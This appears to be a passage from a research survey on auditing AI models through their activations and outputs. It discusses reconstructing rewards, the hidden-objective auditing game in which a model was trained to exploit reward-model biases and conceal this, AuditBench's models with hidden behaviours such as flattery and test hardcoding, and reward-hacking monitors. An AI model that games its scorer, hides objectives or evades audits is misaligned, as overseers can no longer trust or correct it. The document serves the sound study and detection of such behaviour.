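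Human votes on Arena's leaderboard support the combined reward. FLUX.2 rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points after the full procedure, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The version trained without detectors reached 1,190, and the 12-point difference is within the reported margin of 13, so these votes don't establish that the detectors helped. The team works at Arena, which runs the leaderboard and supplied the training prompts and votes, so a test on another platform would be stronger evidence.

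The detectors cover only the two exploits the team found by inspecting images. Any other exploit keeps earning reward until someone notices it and writes a new rule.

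## Recovering what a generator learned from its scorer

Repairing a scorer does not correct a generator that has already trained on it. To find out what the generator learned from the scorer, including its mistakes, an auditor has to infer a reward from the generator's answers or activations. An auditor can do this without the original scorer, but the answers and activations never fully determine the reward.

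### Why the answer is not unique

Different rewards can produce the same generator. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the generator, and neither does halving all the rewards while doubling $\beta$. The generator's behaviour therefore shows how strongly it learned to favour one answer over another to the same prompt, but only in unknown units.

A limited sample of answers can also leave the reward ambiguous. If length and politeness always occur together in the sample, a reward of 2 for length and 0 for politeness fits the data as well as a reward of 1 for each. Only answers that are long and rude, or short and polite, can distinguish these rewards. Training may also stop before the generator encounters some of the scorer's errors, and those errors can't be recovered from its behaviour.

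### Reconstructing a reward from answers

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply it to a tuned language model $\pi_E$ and the baseline $\pi_0$ it was trained from. They need answers from both models, but not access to the original scorer.

For each prompt, they mix one answer from the tuned model with four from the baseline. They then train a new network $R_\theta$ to pick out the tuned model's answer:

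$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{4}\exp R_\theta(x,y_j)}$$

If the network scores the tuned model's answer at 2 and each of the four baseline answers at 0, it gives the correct choice a probability of $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or 0.65. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, 0.43.

This recovers a reward because the probability that answer $y_i$ came from the tuned model is proportional to $\pi_E(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x)$. If the tuned model is the ideal policy for a reward $r$, this ratio equals $\exp(\beta r)/Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the same for all five answers, so it cancels. The best possible network therefore learns $\beta r$ plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which is the log-ratio that DPO uses. Beigi and colleagues prove that this constant is the only ambiguity left once the scale is fixed. They argue that an auditor only needs a reward that explains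 how the model's behaviour changed, not the original reward.

### From a reward to a scorecard

The second step splits the reconstructed reward into features. $R_\theta$ ends in a linear layer with weights $w$, so a TopK SAE trained on its last activation $h$ gives the same kind of sum as in an ordinary reward model. Beigi and colleagues add a term to the SAE's loss that protects the reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big(w^\top h - w^\top \hat h\big)^2$$

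Suppose $w = (2,0)$, $h = (1,1)$ and $\lambda = 1$. The reconstructions $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ each have a squared error of 0.25. The first leaves the reward at 2, so its loss is 0.25. The second lowers the reward to 1, so its loss is 1.25. The SAE therefore learns to put its errors where they do not affect the score.

The result is a scorecard that lists each feature's contribution to an answer's reward. To find the features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues use a small set of answers that people have already labelled as hacked. They compare a feature's average contribution on these answers, $\bar H_i$, with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

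$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flag features that raise the reward on hacked answers and have an index $H_i$ above 2. For example, a padding feature that contributes 1.5 on hacked answers, against a usual 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, has an index of 3, so they flag it. A helpfulness feature that contributes 2.0, against a usual 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of 0.4, so they don't flag it even though it contributes more.

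Behaviour determines only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, but this index compares contributions across prompts. A feature that tracks a prompt's topic could therefore look like a hacking feature just because the hacked examples come from certain topics. Comparing hacked and ordinary answers to the same prompts would avoid this.

### Detection and repair

Beigi and colleagues used five existing reward models to train generators from the same Llama-2-7B baseline, so that they knew the true reward in each case. They then reconstructed each reward from the generators' answers and compared it with the original. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.89, although they write in the text that it was at least 0.89 in every case. On average, the reconstructed and original rewards scored the same answer higher in 86% of pairs.

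Beigi and colleagues also trained new generators on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new generators' answers to those of the original tuned models in 45.8–49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This is good evidence that the reconstruction captures most of what the original models learned from tuning, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model whose baseline is available.

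The summed contributions of the flagged features separated hacked from ordinary answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86–0.91, compared with 0.68–0.72 for the original reward and 0.58–0.79 for simple rules such as length. The abstract claims a precision above 90%, but the areas under the precision-recall curve are only 0.78–0.84.

The scorecard then splits the reward into a clean part and a hacking part, which Beigi and colleagues use in four repairs:

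- Method A retrains the generator on the clean part alone.
- Method B also subtracts the hacking part, multiplied by a penalty strength.
- Method C maximises the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a ceiling.
- Method D samples 16 answers per prompt, keeps the one with the best result under method B's formula, and fine-tunes the generator on these answers.

Suppose one answer has a clean reward of 2 and a hacking reward of 1.5, and a second has 1.8 and 0.1. Method A still ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 1.8. Method B, with a penalty strength of 1, ranks the second higher, by 1.7 to 0.5.

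The table covers three kinds of hacking. The first two columns come from an experiment with a separate "gold" reward that stands for true quality. The gap is the training reward minus the gold reward. The third column shows how often answers were both longer and worse than an alternative. InfoRM is an earlier method that changes how the reward model is trained.

| Method | Gold reward | Gap | Longer and worse | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
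|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

All four repairs did better than the older methods on the first four measures. Method D was the weakest of the four on these measures but needs only 5–10 GPU-hours, compared with 20–50 for the others.

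The comparison gives IR³ an advantage, however, because its repairs use labelled examples of the hacking they are meant to stop. Beigi and colleagues estimate that about 100–500 examples are enough, and acknowledge that needing them limits the method to known kinds of hacking. A classifier trained on the same examples and used as a penalty would be a fairer baseline. Comparing IR³ with it would show how much the reconstruction and the SAE add.

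### Reading feedback from activations

An earlier approach is to look for the effects of feedback in the generator's own activations, without reconstructing the reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that results from training on feedback and improves performance on the training task.

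They tuned three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. The reward was the sum of the words' sentiment ratings in VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4, so the true feedback was known for every word. They took sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the implied reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implied reward for "awful". Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict these values from SAE reconstructions of activations in the five MLP layers that had changed most during tuning.

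The probe's predictions barely matched the real ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.093 for the best model and 0.023 for the worst. Ignoring ties, 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It was better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative words correctly. Still, it rated "precious" at −0.81, while the true value was 2.7.

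In a second experiment, on models tuned to be either helpful or toxic, probes only had to distinguish rewarded text from penalised text, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. The two kinds of text therefore produce different activations, but a model that had never received feedback might separate them just as well. The sentiment experiment does not rule this out either, because its baseline was a probe with random weights. Running the same probes on the models before tuning would show what the feedback added.

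To get around the non-uniqueness problem, the method also relies on the strong assumption that a larger distance between activations means a larger reward. But a word could move the activations a long way for reasons unrelated to reward, such as being rare.

To test some of the features, Marks and colleagues switched off those that GPT-4 had labeled as relevant to the task. This lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and made no difference in the third.

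### A model with a hidden objective

A generator may also have learned an objective more general than a set of preferences. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* tested whether people could discover one. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

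*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its objective. Its pretraining text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without admitting it.

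The other five biases, which the model has only read about, help with the non-uniqueness problem. A model that exploits the 47 trained biases may have learned 47 separate habits, or it may have learned to please reward models. Only the second explanation predicts that training on the 47 will also make it exploit the other five.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports this generalisation in a version of the model rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B. DPO training increased the model's use of five held-out biases, even though the researchers had removed every DPO example to which those biases applied. Supervised fine-tuning on high-reward answers did not generalise in the same way.

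*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original study discovered the objective. Unusual prompts revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour.

It is less clear what SAEs contributed beyond a search of the training data. The original interpretability audit used an SAE trained on the synthetic documents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents and found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to success. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. They suggest that an SAE trained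 on those documents may work as a complicated search engine for them, so an auditor who can search the documents directly may gain little from the SAE.

The Llama replication offers weaker but more encouraging evidence. After further training to resist questioning, its model no longer revealed the objective under either kind of unusual prompt. A standard SAE, trained without the synthetic documents, still had a feature that was active on those documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. However, in the original Llama this feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers also knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they did not test whether an auditor would have noticed it.

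### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the original model again with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

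An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given an NLA and an SAE, both trained on generic text without the synthetic documents. An audit succeeded if the agent established that the model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model biases. Agents with the NLA could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and found descriptions of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. It did not reliably improve success in any setting.

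Agents that could search only the pretraining data often queried "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA did not help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and searched there first.

The NLA succeeded partly because the team trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the bias behind them. The successful NLA also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it already had some knowledge of the documents. An auditor can also start from a copy, but would not know the right layer in advance. NLAs also invent details, so the team gives more weight to themes that recur across several tokens than to single claims.

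An intervention on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model uses. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and steered Opus along the difference between the two activations. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did.

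### Interpretability tools against better prompts

*AuditBench* broadens the test from one model with one objective to 56 models, built by training Llama 3.3 70B in four ways on each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or agreeing with users who are wrong. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

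| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts at once. The success of white-box tools, which read or change activations, depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour had been trained. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents describing the behaviour and only lightly trained to hide it, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by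 about 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm partly because it made them admit to faults they did not have.

SAEs helped little overall. The one clear exception was a model sceptical of AI regulation, where adding an SAE raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Forcing the first words with a helper model led to 15 successful runs.

Despite these results, activations may still contain at least as much useful information as answers. *AuditBench* took its SAE readings from 50 generic prompts, whereas the agents with NLAs could provoke a suspicious answer and then examine it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

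The agent's skill was another limit. One model had learned to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, a common form of reward hacking. The SAE showed a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was hardcoding the answers.

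## Predicting a generator's failures from its internal state

An audit can show that a generator has a fault, but users also need to know which of its outputs are wrong. Researchers try to use activations to forecast a failure before the model starts its answer, detect one while the model is writing, or predict failure on a new kind of input. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so a detector that uses them is worth building only if it beats methods that use outputs alone. These methods include measuring the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and having a second model judge the answer.

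### What a detection score means

A detector gives each output a score, and a higher score means a fault is more likely. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two faulty outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and four correct ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty output scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

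To use the detector, a developer picks a threshold and raises an alarm for every output above it. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{real alarms} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Precision depends on how common faults are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the detector catches 90% of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct outputs. It catches 90 of the 100 faulty outputs and flags 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 90 of its 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. If half of the outputs were faulty, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it compares faulty outputs with correct ones regardless of their proportions.

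A precision of 15% can still be useful. A reviewer who checks only the flagged outputs reads 6% of all outputs and finds 90% of the faults. But software that blocks every flagged output would block more than five correct ones for each faulty one. For half of the flagged outputs to be faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

### Foreseeing errors on unfamiliar inputs

A detector trained on familiar inputs may rely on patterns that disappear when the inputs change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors stay more accurate when inputs change if they use activations that cause the model's answers. They started from known explanations of how Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a task, then used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents each variable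 in those explanations.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model is still using the same procedure. One of their tasks uses sentences like the earlier example about Mary, John and the drink. The key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and save the activations that represent the position. Suppose the model answers with the first name.
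2. Take a sentence that the model is known to complete correctly, such as one about Anna and Tom, and insert the saved activations.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Anna", the first name in that sentence.
4. Repeat with other verified sentences. The share of matching answers is the score.

If nine of ten sentences give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new sentence is probably right. A score of 0.5 suggests that the model did not compute the position properly. However, a model that firmly represents the wrong position can still get a high score if the researcher infers the position from the model's answer instead of from the sentence.

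The second method, value probing, needs fewer runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the activations, then use the probability of the most likely value as the score. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.97, the answer is more likely to be right than if it gives 0.55. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are rare when a model is accurate.

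Huang and colleagues used five tasks. One was the task with names. In the others, the model had to decide whether a price fell within a range (PriceTag), recall facts (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and follow an instruction (UnlearnHP). They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten changes. For output confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

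| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Output confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Probe at causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
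| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On PriceTag, the probe at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar inputs, but only 0.63 with a new currency symbol. A developer who tested it only on familiar prompts would not have seen this drop. Counterfactual simulation fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.86, and was the best method for eight of the ten changes.

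Part of this advantage comes from the probe's location. Moving the same kind of probe to the causal variable raised its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81 on names in a new language. On MMLU and UnlearnHP the two probes scored almost the same, probably because the last prompt token already represents the variable. The rest comes from the intervention and depends on being able to recognise the answer in the output. When Huang and colleagues scored only the first few tokens on PriceTag, counterfactual simulation did no better than output confidence.

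The method beats output confidence by a wide margin when the task's mechanism is well understood, as with names and prices, but only by a small margin on MMLU and UnlearnHP, where the mechanism is only partly known. Its lead of 0.03 on UnlearnHP is smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.06. Confidence was also unreliable on UnlearnHP, where one version of it scored 0.93 when the prompt was made longer and 0.49 when it was rephrased. The comparisons don't include a stronger model acting as a judge, which would be the natural choice for a developer who doesn't know the mechanism.

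A variable can strongly affect the answer and still predict errors poorly, as some representations in early layers did. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a user whose model is right 92% of the time would see many more false alarms than they might expect from these scores.

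### Checking each step of a calculation

Many tasks have no known mechanism to check against. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) instead looks for statistical signs of error in attribution graphs. Its method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), replaces the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and builds a graph for each step of a written solution. It summarises each graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and how densely they connect. A classifier then learns to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones using these numbers.

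They tested it on evaluating true-or-false (Boolean) expressions, on arithmetic with up to ten operations and on GSM8K. For the first two, they kept only labels on which a larger language model and a computer program agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They discarded everything after the first error in each solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The table gives AUROCs, except in the second and last columns.

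| Dataset | Wrong steps | Best output-based score | Linear probe | CRV | CRV, before the step | False alarms when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 80% |

CRV beat every output-based score and every probe on all three datasets. But errors are rare, which limits its use. At a threshold that catches 95% of the arithmetic errors, about 3% of the alarms would be real. On GSM8K, 8% would be real, barely above the 6.6% from flagging steps at random. A higher threshold gives fewer alarms, but a larger share of them are real. Averaged over all levels of recall, CRV's precision on arithmetic is 29%, compared with 6% for the best output-based score.

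The baselines may also be weak. The linear probe uses the average activation over a whole step, and on two of the datasets it performed best on the token embeddings, which the model's layers have not yet processed. The Boolean dataset has only about 250 wrong steps, about 50 of them in the test set, so the scores on that dataset are uncertain.

The "before the step" column shows forecasts, because Zhao and colleagues built these graphs at the last token of the preceding step, before the model had written the calculation. On arithmetic, the forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.86, well above the 0.76 that the best output-based score reached after the step. Some of this may reflect difficulty, since long expressions cause more errors and a classifier could learn to recognise them. CRV kept its advantage when the team compared problems with the same number of operations, but they used graphs built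 after the step. The same comparison for the earlier graphs would show whether they predict particular errors or just hard problems.

The signs of an error were mostly specific to one kind of task. In the next table, each row is a training set and each column is a test set.

| Classifier trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
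| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| None (best output-based score) | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

A CRV classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on school word problems than the output-based score, even though those problems also involve arithmetic. In two of the transfers between datasets, the classifier did worse than chance. Training on all three datasets restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but only if its training data includes examples of each. CRV is therefore a poor choice for predicting failures on a new kind of input, a task on which Huang and colleagues' causal variables did well.

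Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication. When the team set this feature to zero, the model computed 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

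These interventions are good evidence that the features affected those two answers. But the multiplication feature was in the last layer, where a feature acts almost directly on the next token. Suppressing it stopped the wrong operation, but this doesn't explain why the model multiplied too early. Two examples are also too few to show how often such a correction works or would spoil a correct step. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a research instrument and consider it too slow for everyday checking.

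### Invented names, dates and citations

For invented facts, simpler detectors already work well. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that flag made-up people, dates and citations as a model writes them. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support.

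The probe reads the activation of each token $i$ in a late layer and computes a probability $p_i$. The score for a whole name or date $s$ is the highest probability among its tokens:

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

The maximum matters because the error may be in a single token. For example, only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. If the tokens score 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase scores 0.9, whereas an average would give 0.31. Early in training, the loss penalises the probe for errors on every token. Later, the loss depends increasingly on the highest-scoring token, so the probe doesn't have to flag the correct words "born in".

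The main output-based alternative was semantic entropy. To compute it, a researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups. If ten samples all give 1912, the entropy is 0. If five give 1912 and five give 1915, it is 0.69. This detects uncertainty, but it misses an invented date that the model repeats in every sample.

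On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 and the linear probe had 0.87. Adding LoRA weights trained jointly with the probe raised its AUROC to 0.90. The probe also takes much less compute than semantic entropy, because it uses activations the model computes anyway, while semantic entropy requires the model to generate extra answers. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions, but probes trained on short answers worked less well on long ones. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although the team had trained them only on facts.

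Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect fabrications in text written by another. The probe had no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so some of the signal must be in the text itself. This complicates the claim that the probe reads the generator's internal state. It also means that people without access to a commercial chatbot's activations could run its answers through an open model and apply a probe there.

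Labelling errors limit how accurately anyone can measure these probes' performance. In a test on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. If 30% of the items in ordinary answers were invented and these rates held, about 31% of the items labelled "invented" would actually be correct. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. Web search would probably detect invented items better than the probe, but it costs more. This experiment can't compare the two because the labels came from web search.

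Activations may also give a warning before the answer begins. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes earlier work that found directions for "I know this entity" and "I don't know this entity". According to Obeso and colleagues, such directions affect whether the model tries to answer or declines. A system could therefore read them as soon as the model has processed the question.

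When a probe detects a hallucination, the simplest response is to have the model decline to answer, as Obeso and colleagues did when the risk was high. Steering the model towards the truth may be harder. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that activation probes could detect hallucinations, but that the steering it tested did not correct them. AxBench found the same gap between detecting a concept and controlling it.

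### Monitoring for reward hacking

Reward hacking is harder to label than a factual error because it depends on what the task was meant to achieve. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied it in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. For each model, they trained one LoRA adapter (a set of added weights) on ordinary instructions alone and another on School of Reward Hacks alone, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is scored. They trained four more on mixtures that contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples.

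The monitor uses SAEs on the model's last four layers. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, a linear classifier turns the SAE features into a probability $p_{t,\ell}$, and the monitor averages these over all tokens $T$ and layers $L$:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|\,|T|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

The monitor flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the SAEs and classifiers only on the fully benign and fully hacking adapters, so the mixtures tested whether the monitor works on models outside its training data. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's labels for whether each answer exploited the scoring. The table gives F1 scores for answers written without a reasoning section.

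| Reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The classifier's training labels record which adapter wrote a text, not whether the text exploited anything, so these strong scores may overstate how well it detects exploits. The hacking adapter probably wrote some honest answers, which were also labelled "hack". The classifier may have learned to recognise other traces of the fine-tuning, such as its style. The monitor's average probability also rose with the share of hacking examples, but in that case the rise would measure how much of this training an adapter had received. That is useful for screening adapters but not for finding the answers that cheat.

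The F1 scores do not rule this out, because a monitor can get a high F1 by flagging every answer. If GPT-4o judged 80% of an adapter's answers to be hacks, such a monitor would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. To show that the monitor can tell hacks from honest answers, the team would need to report an AUROC within each adapter, or at least the share of answers that GPT-4o called hacks. The reported F1 of 1.00 on the benign adapter is also hard to interpret, since F1 for hacks is undefined if there are none.

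The experiment has no output-based baseline because GPT-4o's judgements serve as the ground truth. A developer who used GPT-4o as the monitor would match these labels perfectly. Human labels on a sample of answers would allow a comparison between GPT-4o and the activation monitor. For now, the main argument for reading activations is speed, because the monitor produces a probability at every token, while a judge usually scores only the finished answer.

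When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the signal's timing differed between families. In Llama, the signal was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon resembled Qwen after training on few hacking examples, but its signal was more even after training on many. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens, so a monitor that reads only the first part of an answer would work better on Llama than on Qwen. Given the training labels, though, the curves may show when the traces of fine-tuning are strongest rather than when a model starts to cheat.

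Wilhelm and colleagues also found that written reasoning raised the monitor's average probability of hacking for some adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, mostly in Llama and Falcon. They interpret this as reasoning amplifying a tendency to hack. But the monitor reads the reasoning in one case and the answer in the other, so monitoring the final answer in both would be a fairer test.

### When a diffusion model lands between its training images

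A diffusion model can draw a hand with six fingers even when every hand in its training data has five. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini et al., 2024) attributes such errors to mode interpolation. Training data often form separate clusters, called modes, and the model sometimes produces samples in the empty space between two of them.

They first showed this with single numbers instead of images. The training data were 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. A diffusion model trained on them occasionally produced numbers between the clusters, where the training data had none. When they moved the third cluster to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and its neighbour. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbouring clusters. More training data and more denoising steps also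 reduced their number.

The cause is a sharp jump that the network cannot learn exactly. Suppose the only training examples are −1 and +1, and the model receives a noisy value $x$ with noise variance $s^2$. The weighted-average formula for perfect denoising then gives the estimate

$$\hat x_0 = \tanh(x/s^2)$$

At a noise variance of 1, the input 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.05, and −0.05 gives −0.05. At a variance of 0.01, near the end of denoising, the same inputs give almost exactly +1 and −1. So the ideal estimate jumps from one cluster to the other as $x$ crosses zero. A neural network learns a smoother curve, so inputs near zero get estimates between the clusters, and the sample can end up there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact formula for their clusters, the stray samples disappeared, which is strong evidence for the explanation in these simple cases.

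It also suggests a way to detect the error. At every step, the model's noise estimate implies a prediction $\hat x_0^{(t)}$ of the finished sample. A normal sample settles in one cluster, so its predictions stop changing. A sample between clusters lies where the estimate is steep, so small movements keep changing its prediction. Aithal and colleagues measure the variance of the predictions over $n$ chosen steps:

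$$\mathrm{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big(\hat x_0^{(t)} - \bar x_0\big)^2$$

Here $\bar x_0$ is the average prediction. If four successive predictions are 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, the variance is 0.00005. If they are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.05, a thousand times as large. The next table shows how well a threshold on this variance separated faulty samples from good ones.

| Training data | Faulty samples removed | Good samples kept |
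|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters in a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Drawings of simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

No picture in the shapes dataset had two shapes of the same type, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. At that rate, half of the pictures the filter removes are good. The test on hands used about 130 generated images that the team had labelled, 40 of which had missing or extra fingers. If only 5% of a generator's hands were faulty, about 18% of the alarms would be correct.

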